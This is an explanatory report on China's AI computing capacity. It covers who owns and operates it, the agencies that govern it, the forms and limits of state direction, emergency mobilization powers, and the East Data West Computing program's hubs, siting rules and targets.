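# China's national computing network and the state share of its AI compute

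## Who builds and uses AI computing capacity in China

The national computing network is a Chinese government program to connect, monitor and schedule computing capacity across the country. Part of that capacity is AI compute, which comes from chips that speed up AI work and is listed in Chinese statistics as intelligent computing power. Its owners include private internet companies, state-owned telecom companies, city governments and research institutes. How much of it the state directs depends on what one counts, because a state company may own a building but not the chips inside, and a ministry may influence the location of a privately funded data center.

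### What an AI data center consists of

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI hardware, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that run specialized AI hardware and have the same hardware owner or facility operator. The hardware owner and the facility operator can be different companies.

Many of the chips that do the calculations are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games. Most of the best ones come from the US company Nvidia. A server holds several of these chips (four or eight for Nvidia's H100), along with ordinary processors, memory and storage. Fast links between servers let thousands of chips work on a single model. The building supplies electricity and cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that these overheads add 20 to 50% to the power capacity the computing equipment needs. Fiber lines connect the site to its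 users, who may be in another province.

Ownership is split because chips and buildings require different resources. Chips are usually the largest expense and fall behind newer models within a few years. A building lasts for decades but needs land, permits and a grid connection, which a specialized landlord or telecom company may already have.

Arrangements for building, owning and using AI data centers differ from site to site. At Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, the data center company VNET develops the campus, and in March 2024 it announced a signing ceremony with the city government and an investment company, Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings. Huawei probably made the chips. ByteDance may own and use them, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 profile *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which marks this as speculative. At Zhangbei in Hebei province, Alibaba owns the chips and probably uses them itself, according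 to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. At Shaoguan in the south, China Telecom owns and operates a center with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, according to *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, a list by the consultancy Blackridge Research.

The user can be yet another company, because cloud providers rent out their chips. In its ownership statistics, Epoch AI counts rented capacity under the cloud provider, not the AI developer using it.

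### The companies and institutions

The internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, here called the platforms, are among the largest private builders of AI computing capacity in China. Alibaba began in online retail and now runs a cloud business, designs chips and develops the Qwen models. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. ByteDance owns TikTok. Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models. Baidu runs a search engine and has a chip unit, Kunlunxin. *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (Goldman Sachs, 2025) forecast that China's top internet firms would together invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15 to 20% of the investment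 it expected from their US counterparts.

Huawei, the telecom equipment maker, is China's main designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts domestic chips and attributes more than three quarters of their total computing performance to Ascend models. Huawei also keeps chips for itself, including those in a large data center in Inner Mongolia described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Huawei therefore supplies some of the firms it competes with for cloud customers.

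AI start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai develop models that rival those of the platforms but own far less hardware. A Maybank analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) considers Moonshot AI and MiniMax the most exposed to a shortage, because they would have to rent capacity from their rivals. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as now partially state-owned.

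Independent operators such as VNET and GDS build data centers and lease space, power and cooling to other companies. RCR Wireless (2025) counts GDS among China's leading operators.

The central government controls China's three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. They run the country's telephone and fiber networks and also own data centers and cloud businesses, whose customers are mainly government bodies and state-owned enterprises, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The operators were early to build inland. China Telecom began work on a data center at Horinger, near the Inner Mongolian capital, in 2011, and China Mobile later opened a very large one nearby, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*.

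Cities also build computing capacity, often through investment companies they own and use to finance infrastructure such as roads and industrial parks. More than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers, with large technology firms and state-owned enterprises leading the work, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. The central government has encouraged cities to build somewhat ahead of demand. State laboratories, such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, run clusters for publicly funded research.

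### The government agencies

Four central agencies matter most for computing, and their powers differ in kind.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's planning ministry. The US-China Business Council's *National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)* (2020) lists industry policy, fixed-asset investment and the development of western China among the ministry's responsibilities. A policy of moving data centers to the west involves all three.

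The National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages, opened on October 25, 2023, to plan the digital economy and foster the construction of data infrastructure (Xinhua, *China inaugurates national data administration*, 2023). The reform plan, translated in DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration* (2023), transferred some duties to it from the office of the Party's cybersecurity commission. The administration also publishes the official figures for national computing capacity.

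The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets industrial plans, policies and technical standards and oversees the communications sector, according to a profile by CSIS, a Washington think tank. This lets it influence how data centers perform, whoever owns them. Its *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) launched a campaign to make data centers faster, more reliable and more energy-efficient, chiefly for AI. MIIT's work overlaps with that of the planners, and it prepared guidelines for national data infrastructure jointly with the NDRC and the National Data Administration.

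The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) represents the state as owner of the companies it supervises. Under SASAC's *Interim Regulations on Supervision and Management* (2003), state-asset regulators can appoint or remove the heads of the enterprises they oversee, or propose such changes. According to Asia Society's *State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC)*, SASAC shares supervision of centrally owned companies with the Communist Party's personnel department, and its performance evaluations strongly influence what those companies do. Local SASAC offices supervise local state firms. China Mobile therefore answers to both MIIT, its industry regulator, and SASAC, its owner's representative, while Alibaba answers only to MIIT.

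### Units of computing capacity

Engineers rate AI chips by how many calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, they can perform per second. One PFLOPS is a million billion (10<sup>15</sup>) calculations per second. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>), or 1,000 PFLOPS. Local Chinese documents shorten PFLOPS to "P", so a "500P" center has a capacity of 0.5 EFLOPS. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official national total for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million PFLOPS, which equals 1,590 EFLOPS.

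A figure in EFLOPS means little without its precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and FP16 uses 16. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact, but the chip can process more of them in the same time, and AI models usually tolerate the loss of exactness.

Take the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022 and which has become the usual yardstick. NVIDIA lists its FP16 speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1.979 PFLOPS. That number assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips certain zeros in the data. Without it the speed is half as high, as University of Tübingen's *H100* (2026) notes. One H100 therefore delivers about 1 PFLOPS at FP16, and 1,000 of them deliver about 1,000 PFLOPS, which is 1 EFLOPS. The same 1,000 chips give quite different totals at other precisions:

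| Precision | One H100, peak without sparsity | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 1.98 PFLOPS | 1.98 EFLOPS |
| FP16 | 0.99 PFLOPS | 0.99 EFLOPS |
| TF32 (a shortened form of FP32 for AI work) | 0.49 PFLOPS | 0.49 EFLOPS |
| FP32 | 0.067 PFLOPS | 0.067 EFLOPS |

The FP16 total is about 15 times the FP32 total, although nobody has added a chip.

Researchers outside China often count in H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, using 16-bit speeds for chips that cannot do 8-bit work. The Ulanqab campus has about 123,000 H100-equivalents by this method. That is 243 EFLOPS at 8 bits, or roughly 122 EFLOPS at FP16 if converted at the H100's rate.

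H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market within the export limits of the time, and ChinaTalk converts about 1.5 million of them into only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 moves data in and out of memory so quickly that it may run a finished model for users better than an H100 does. Peak ratings are also a poor guide to how well a chip's software works, which is a particular concern with Chinese chips. Electricity use is not a good substitute, because sites that draw similar power can differ widely in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment draws 169 megawatts at Alibaba's Zhangbei site and 170 at Huawei's Horinger site, but the H20s it assumes at Zhangbei amount to 32,000 H100-equivalents and the Ascend chips at Horinger to 81,000.

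### Why computing is scarce, and why the state's share matters

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, citing national security. It bars sales of Nvidia's most advanced lines, Blackwell and Rubin, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). In 2026 it loosened the rules for an older chip, the H200, in return for a 25% share of sales. But Kok and colleagues reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had since stopped shipping the H200 to China, and that Beijing, which wants firms to buy Chinese chips, had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

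Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap, in part because the US and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimates in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced chips as Huawei and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC have for theirs, which are a generation or more behind. High-bandwidth memory, another essential component, is also in short supply. According to the analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed, SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the newest chips. Rhodium Group does, however, expect China to have enough electricity in 2030 to match total US computing capacity, even with hardware that needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same work.

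Chinese firms have made up part of the shortfall by renting chips abroad. Overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to them, according to an estimate from the advisory firm Hutong Research that Kok and colleagues cite. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule to restrict this remote access too. The rule took effect on November 19 and requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the change "sets everyone back in China", Chan reported.

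When chips are this scarce, whoever controls them has a large say in who can train an advanced model or offer one to millions of users, so people who study the concentration of power care about who owns them. About 90% of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which leaves companies and governments in most other countries with little to allocate. Within those two countries, it matters whether the state or private firms own the capacity. A government that owns enough chips could build AI for surveillance, censorship or war without a private company's cooperation, and it could give some developers access to computing power while denying it to others. Where private firms hold the chips, the government has to persuade, pay or compel them to cooperate, and a few very large firms may gain power of their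 own.

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity worldwide rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, based on the large AI computers it could identify. That split can't be assumed to hold in China, where a firm can be both commercial and state-controlled. The usual estimates of China's capacity don't show the state's share either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. It groups all mainland buyers together, so it doesn't separate Alibaba from state-owned China Mobile.

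## What it means for computing capacity to be under state direction

State direction is the general term for the Chinese state's power over computing capacity. It takes five forms: the state can own, host, plan, schedule or influence capacity. Ownership is therefore not required, and it doesn't always include deciding what the chips do each day. To tell the forms apart, it helps to ask whose consent the state would need to switch the chips to a different job, and how long the switch would take.

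*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three powers that computing can give a government. It can track who develops and uses AI (visibility), influence which systems get built, when and by whom (allocation), and make developers follow rules (enforcement). The test question concerns the most direct form of allocation, choosing which jobs the computers run.

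Getting consent is only part of the delay in redirecting computing capacity. *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report by the state research institute 中国信通院 (CAICT), divides moving a job into four steps: specifying what the job needs, finding chips that match, sending the data, and running the job. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a line of 100 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours at full speed. In *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好* (杨, 2026), an interview for China Securities Journal, the head of Tencent's cloud business, Dowson Tong, describes the matching step as a very complex optimization problem. There seems to be no published test of how fast anyone could redirect a large Chinese cluster, so times can only be rough estimates. The estimates here assume that the software already works on the chips and that the engineers cooperate.

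### The five forms

Capacity is *owned* if a government body or a state-controlled company owns the chips. To use the chips at China Telecom's center in Shaoguan, the state would need the consent of managers whose superiors it can replace. If the chips were idle or busy with the company's own work, a new job could start within hours or days. If customers had rented them, China Telecom would have to wait for the contracts to end, pay the customers to leave, or break the contracts. Access also depends on which part of the state wants the chips. A ministry in Beijing that wants to use a city's chips has to go through the city government, which may have promised them to local firms.

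*Hosted* capacity consists of chips owned by someone else in a building where a state-controlled company supplies the space, power and network. The host can stop the current job within minutes by cutting the power, but it can't start another one, because the chips' owner normally keeps the administrator passwords. Some hosts have more access, since the services that CAICT lists under hosting include maintaining and configuring the customer's servers. Even then, the host would breach its contract by running its own jobs.

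*Planned* capacity is capacity for which government decides or strongly shapes the location, the amount or the choice of chips. Government has most of this power before construction. Once a private data center is running, government planners need the owner's consent to change what it runs, and their next real opportunity to influence it may come years later, when the owner applies to expand. Planning can still have large effects. Beijing changed which hardware Chinese firms could use by withholding approval for Nvidia's H200, but this gave officials no say over which jobs ran on any particular chip.

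*Scheduled* capacity is capacity to which a state-run platform can assign jobs. State-run platforms include those run by state-owned companies, such as China Telecom's Xirang. The owner has agreed in advance to let the platform use up to a set amount of capacity, and a job could start within minutes or hours if chips are free.

Many platforms called scheduling platforms work more like marketplaces. Under *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a national plan for linking regional and industry platforms, a user first submits a request, and the platform then looks up suitable chips and network routes. MIIT's interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, follows the principle "market-led, government-promoted". It covers "public" computing resources but does not define "public". The ministry's explanation of the plan, *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), describes the aim as capacity that users can query and call on, whoever owns it.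 *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025), from People's Posts and Telecommunications News, reports that the state-owned company INESA connected 15 providers in Shanghai with more than 18,000 PFLOPS (18 EFLOPS) to its platform and made the capacity available for "collaboration and negotiations". If these providers still have to negotiate over the use of their capacity, they have not handed over the right to assign jobs to it.

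Fang Lei, of the private computing supplier Jiuzhang, argued in China Securities Journal that users should combine capacity from several clouds themselves, since they care most about cost. He sees the state's networks as a base for a market in which users can do this.

The wording of official targets can hide the difference between compute that is centrally scheduled and compute that could be. In 2025 Chongqing published a draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, with a 2027 target of 110,000 PFLOPS (110 EFLOPS) of "scheduled" AI compute, meaning compute that the hub schedules centrally. The final version, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), set a target of 100,000 PFLOPS of "schedulable" AI compute. Capacity can be schedulable even if no job has ever reached it through the platform.

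CAICT distinguishes between registering capacity, which means verifying that it exists and describing it, and taking it under management, which can happen at several levels. It reports that by December 2025 the national platform had connected 136 providers with 117 EFLOPS, but doesn't state the numerical precision. The total doesn't distinguish capacity the platform can use under existing agreements from capacity that would need a new one. Under the strict rule, capacity counts as scheduled only if the platform can place a job there without asking the owner again.

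*Influenced* capacity is private, but the state or the Party can shape its owner's decisions through shares, Party bodies, licenses or instructions. The owner still has to give the order, so how long the state waits depends on how much the owner resists. The owner might agree within a day to a small request from its regulator, but bargain for months over one that would drive away customers. Tong told 杨 that Tencent has always been somewhat short of computing capacity, which suggests that a job from outside the company would displace work Tencent wants to run.

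State influence is the hardest form of direction to count. Every data center company needs permits of some kind, so on the widest reading nearly all private capacity in China is influenced. A figure is more useful if the channel of influence is stated, for example capacity whose owner has a state shareholder with a veto.

### Why monitored capacity is a separate category

Capacity is *monitored* if its owner reports it to a government platform or agency. In 2025, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission asked telecom, data center and cloud companies to take part in a national census of computing capacity (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025). They had to report their investment, their number of chips, the share made in China and how full their racks were, as of the end of March 31, 2025. The census covered planned facilities as well as existing ones.

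A company that fills in this form tells officials where its chips are but keeps whatever control it had over them, so the answer to the test question does not change. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* reflects this distinction between reporting and control in how it divides the work. Companies, organized by local authorities, build the regional systems that match users with capacity, which the plan classes as a market service. Local telecom regulators build the systems that issue identifiers and monitor operations, which it classes as supervision.

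Monitoring does make the other forms easier to use. An agency can't ask for idle chips if it doesn't know who has them.

### Six hard cases

Suppose Tencent installs its own servers in a building owned by China Mobile. China Mobile hosts the capacity, but Tencent decides what runs on it. China Mobile could threaten to cut off the electricity, which gives the state some leverage, but it would lose a large customer if it carried out the threat. Counting these servers as China Mobile's would overstate the state's everyday control over them.

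When a state operator rents chips from a private company, the company keeps the title, but the operator chooses the jobs for the length of the lease. The operator can assign those jobs through its own platform, so it schedules capacity that the state doesn't own. If it includes rented chips in its published capacity, it will report more than it owns. A count limited to state-owned chips would leave out capacity that the state could redirect within days.

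In a city-owned center run by a private firm, the city or its investment company owns the chips, but the firm has the passwords, the engineers and the customer contracts. A new job could start within days if the firm agrees, but if it refuses, the city may need weeks or months to replace it. Idle capacity would shorten the wait. 中国信通院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) reports that the use of AI computing centers varies widely and that centers led by local governments or state investors in particular have yet to deliver their full value, which suggests that some capacity may be idle.

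Alibaba's private data center at Zhangbei is in a hub, one of the eight regions that the central government has designated for data centers. Its capacity is planned, because officials shaped the choice of location. But Alibaba can switch the chips from training a model to serving one without anyone's permission, and the state would have to ask Alibaba to make that change.

A start-up may have state money several layers behind its shareholders. Look-through ownership traces each shareholder back to its final owners and multiplies the stakes along the way. If a ministry owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a start-up, the state's look-through share is only 26%, but the state has a majority at both levels and can probably appoint the start-up's managers. If a fully state-owned fund holds 4% of the start-up, the state can't give it orders without special rights. The percentage alone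 therefore doesn't show whose consent is needed to redirect the start-up's computing capacity. If the start-up rents its chips, it can redirect only the share it has rented, on the cloud provider's terms.

If a Chinese firm rents chips in Southeast Asia, Beijing could press it to run a different job on them, and the job could start within hours or days. Beijing would have much less power over the company that owns the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data center because of its location or the nationality of the company that runs it, and that several governments may claim the same one. Whether a claim becomes control depends on enforcement power, international agreements and the company's cooperation. In the paper's dataset of 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States,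 US companies operated 48% by investment value and Chinese companies 5%. The data end in 2024 and probably understate the Chinese share, but many foreign owners clearly answer to other governments first. If the chips are advanced American ones, the US remote-access rule of November 2026 may also end the rental.

The table gives the everyday answer for each case.

| Case | Owner of the chips | Form of state direction | Consent needed for a different job | Rough time |
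|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private platform in a China Mobile hall | The platform | Hosted; often also influenced | The platform's | Days if it agrees |
| State operator renting private chips | A private company | Scheduled; also hosted if the chips are in the operator's building | The operator's, and that of any customers using the chips | Hours to days |
| City-owned center run by a private firm | The city or its company | Owned | The city's and, in practice, the private firm's | Days; weeks or months if the firm refuses |
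| Private data center in a hub | A private company | Planned; often also influenced | The private company's | Days if it agrees |
| Start-up with distant state money | The start-up or its cloud provider | Influenced, if the stake carries real rights | The start-up's | Days if it agrees |
| Chinese firm renting in Southeast Asia | Usually another company | None over the chips; influence over the tenant | The tenant's, within the provider's terms | Hours to days, while the rental lasts |

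### Why the forms cannot be added

The same chip can be under several forms of state direction at once, as three imaginary sites of 10 EFLOPS each at FP16 show. At the first, in a hub, China Telecom owns the chips and assigns jobs through its platform, so the capacity is owned, planned and scheduled. At the second, also in a hub, a private company with a state shareholder keeps its chips in a China Mobile data hall, so the capacity is hosted, planned and influenced. The third belongs to another private company with a state shareholder and is outside the hubs, so its capacity is only influenced.

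| Form | Capacity | Share of the 30 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 10 EFLOPS | 33% |
| Hosted | 10 EFLOPS | 33% |
| Planned | 20 EFLOPS | 67% |
| Scheduled | 10 EFLOPS | 33% |
| Influenced | 20 EFLOPS | 67% |

The rows add up to 70 EFLOPS, more than twice what exists, because some chips appear in more than one row. Counting each chip once corrects the total, but the state's share still depends on which forms of direction are included. One analyst could correctly report that the state controls 33% of this capacity (the chips it owns), another 67% (the chips it owns or hosts) and a third 100% (the chips under any form of direction). A reader who saw only the percentage could not tell whether the state can start a job within an hour or merely had a say over a building permit.

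Figures by country can also be mistaken for measures of state ownership. The "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines state and private buyers, and Epoch AI warns that it "does not mean Chinese government ownership of compute." Epoch AI also assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and some chips that it credits to one company may partly belong to investors or to the data center's developer. Its data can be used to estimate China's total AI compute, but not the state's share of it.

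### Everyday direction and emergency command

The answers so far apply to ordinary times, when a private owner can refuse or at least negotiate. In a war or a grave crisis, the state could take the chips. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that China's legislature adopted a revised National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026 and that it took effect on October 1.

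The final text of the National Defense Mobilization Law appears in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Under Article 13, the legislature's Standing Committee decides on national or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, Article 14 lets the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, while reporting to it.

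The April 2026 draft, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), would let governments from the county level up requisition facilities and equipment that organizations own or use, after a decision to mobilize and if reserves could not meet the need in time. That wording is broad enough to include servers. The armed forces would submit their needs, and the government would register the property, give the holder a receipt, and later return the property and pay compensation. If a company refused, the government could force it to comply and fine it. The cabinet and the military commission could also impose controls on telecoms, information networks and energy supply, all of which a data center needs.

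The final law's chapter on the same subject adds expropriation, the permanent taking of property, to its title. Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), in China Daily's English text, already allowed the state to expropriate or requisition equipment and facilities for mobilization, with compensation for direct economic losses.

Under mobilization, the state no longer needs the owner's consent, which completely changes the first half of the test question. The second half, about putting the capacity to use, changes much less, because someone must still move the data, adapt the software and keep the machines running. The people who know how to do this are employed by the company that lost its chips.

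Analysts disagree about how clearly peacetime and emergency can be separated. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that AI developers and infrastructure companies already have duties to the mobilization system in peacetime, and that the state treats their technology as convertible to military use. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, argues that the new law greatly increases the state's ability to mobilize technological and digital resources quickly, but does not consider it revolutionary. It adds that the Party leadership has in effect taken over the decision from state bodies, which would make the Standing Committee's vote a formality.

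Hoffman is right that preparation goes on all the time. Article 26 requires the organizations surveyed to supply accurate data on resources that the state could mobilize. Article 60 obliges telecom and cybersecurity organizations, among others, to support national defense and to train for it in peacetime, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a company that sells intelligence on China. But these reporting and training duties don't let officials decide how Alibaba's chips are used day to day.

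The weaker point in the distinction is the trigger for mobilization, because Article 13 covers threats to China's "development interests" as well as to its territory and security. A government could describe a severe technology embargo as a threat to those interests. Private chips therefore stay in private hands partly because of a political judgment that mobilization would do more harm than good.

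If emergency powers counted as state direction, all chips in mainland China would qualify, and the measure would no longer distinguish Alibaba from China Mobile. It would still exclude the servers that Chinese firms rent in Southeast Asia, because Chinese county governments can't requisition equipment there.

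## East Data West Computing: steering where data centers are built

East Data West Computing (东数西算) is the Chinese government's program for steering data centers toward regions with spare land and electricity, many of which are far from the largest cities. It is the main example of planned capacity, and both state-owned and private companies build data centers under it.

### From Guizhou to the 15th Five-Year Plan

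Provinces were trying to attract data centers well before the central government had a program. Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the southwest, started in 2013 with a development zone called Gui'an, which attracted Tencent, Huawei and Apple, according to Sinocities. Inner Mongolia drew up its own strategy in 2016, and Alibaba opened a large center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, the same year.

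According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for the Estonian think tank ICDS, the program's name first appeared in an NDRC document in March 2020. In May 2021 the NDRC and three other central agencies issued the hub plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), which designated eight hubs. The government launched the program on February 17, 2022, and approved ten clusters, the areas inside the hubs where large data centers are supposed to go.

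At the launch, an official named Sun compared the program to China's transfers of water from south to north and electricity from west to east, China Daily reported. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) argues that the state created demand for western electricity by compelling eastern provinces to take it, whatever the price. The comparison holds only in part, because the hub plan does not require companies to use western hubs. A company in Shanghai can keep buying its computing in Shanghai, so the western hubs have to attract customers.

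The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) also stresses the national computing network, and officials now put more weight on planning data centers together with the power grid, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). In April 2026 China's leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and power. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that the official map now has three "computing-electricity coordination zones" in addition to the hubs and clusters.

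### The hubs and the work that suits them

Under the hub plan, four hubs are meant to serve the large populations around them, and the other four to take less urgent work from the whole country.

| Hub | Clusters | Main role in the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Users in the region |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration zone, Wuhu | Users in the region |
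| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Users in the region |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Users in the region |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Less urgent work from all of China |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Less urgent work from all of China |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Less urgent work from all of China |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Less urgent work from all of China |

The plan sorts computing work by latency, the time data take to travel between user and data center. High-frequency trading, connected cars and smart factories should stay in or near cities, with a one-way delay of at most about 10 milliseconds. Video calls, telemedicine and the everyday running of AI models can go to a cluster within 20 milliseconds. Backup, storage and offline analysis can go almost anywhere, and they are the first to move west under the plan.

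Light covers about 200 kilometers of fiber in a millisecond, so 20 milliseconds would be enough for 4,000 kilometers of cable if the equipment added no delay. Indirect routes also add delay. Hanso describes data from Qingyang going west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before heading for the coast. The cost of the line can matter more than the delay. Renting one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which is 75% of the total cost of some computing tasks.

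AI has made western China more useful for data centers than planners could have expected in 2021. No user is waiting while a model trains, and a chatbot that takes seconds to write its answer loses little from another 20 milliseconds of delay. But training data still have to reach the site, and Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (June 2026) reported that the fiber between east and west was struggling to keep up with growth in computing capacity.

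### Which instruments bind private builders

**Siting and project approval.** A central low-carbon plan from late 2021, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, directs new large data centers to the hub clusters "in principle". A 2024 action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, uses tougher wording and calls the program's map a "rigid constraint", but it still only gives the clusters priority, which leaves room for exceptions.

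Large data center projects now need national approval before construction, a measure meant to curb speculative building, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). The requirement applies equally to private and state-owned builders.

In crowded eastern cities, whether a data center gets built can depend on its energy quota, which is permission to use a certain amount of energy. In *上海市经济信息化委关于支持新建数据中心项目用能指标的通知* (2021), Shanghai's economy and information technology commission named the new data centers that would receive quotas. Its 2023 list of approved projects includes an 18-megawatt center for the private operator GDS with 3,000 racks (the cabinets that hold servers). Several other projects on the two lists are exactly the same size, which suggests that the city set the size when it allocated quotas. The computing equipment at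 Alibaba's Zhangbei site draws roughly nine times as much power as one of these centers.

The central agencies promise help with energy quotas for projects inside the hub clusters. The low-carbon plan also forbids local governments from offering land, tax or similar favors to new data centers outside the hubs. Land and energy policy therefore mostly attracts data centers to the hubs, while strictly limiting them in cities that are short of power. The ban on favors may not be fully effective, however. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province outside the hubs, offers subsidies for both computing and electricity.

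**Electricity prices.** Cheap power is the west's strongest attraction for data centers. Green electricity costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, according to Xinhua. At that price, a data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and pay about 307 million yuan. Each additional 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour would add about 88 million yuan. Under the 2024 action plan, officials are to study higher rates for data centers that fall short of efficiency standards, and to abolish discounts that local governments have created on their own for energy-hungry industries.

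**Efficiency limits.** Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment draws 150 megawatts in all; at 1.2 it draws 120. The 2024 action plan set a maximum of 1.25 for new large centers by the end of 2025 and 1.2 for projects in the hubs. Officials check the design in an energy-saving review before construction and can inspect the site afterwards. Shanghai's inspections for 2026 cover computing facilities with more than 800 racks, under *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026).

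These limits formally apply to every builder, but enforcement is uneven. Chongqing's 2026 hub plan gives a PUE of 1.3 for the city's new data centers in 2025 and sets a target of 1.2 for 2027, two years after the national deadline.

The rack-use rate is the share of a data center's racks that are in use. When the government approved the clusters in 2022, it set a target of at least 65% on average, and the 2024 action plan set a lower target of 60% for the country as a whole. Neither target forces a company to fill its racks, but if an area's overall rate is below 50% a year after opening, officials should not, in principle, plan any more clusters or large data centers there. A private builder could lose a project because nearby data centers have too many unused racks. The measure is also crude for AI, because a rack full of idle chips counts as used.

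**The hubs' share of new capacity.** In December 2023 five central agencies set a goal for the hubs to account for more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). This is a target for officials and imposes no duty on any company. The 2024 action plan words it in terms of hub regions, which include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so officials could meet it without moving much computing inland.

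### Results against the targets

The program has done better on its targets for building data centers than on those for filling them. China Daily (2026) reported that Guizhou's computing capacity reached more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times the 2024 level, after the province invested over 22 billion yuan that year. Lian (2026), an article on the statistics bureau's website, says renewable sources supply over 86% of the electricity used by data centers in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Hanso, citing a Beijing telecom association, gives much poorer figures for rack use in three western clusters.

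| Measure | Target for 2025 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs' share of new capacity | Over 60% | Apparently unpublished |
| Guizhou's total capacity | 150 EFLOPS | Over 150 EFLOPS |
| Green power at new centers in hubs | Over 80% | Over 86% at Hohhot's data centers |
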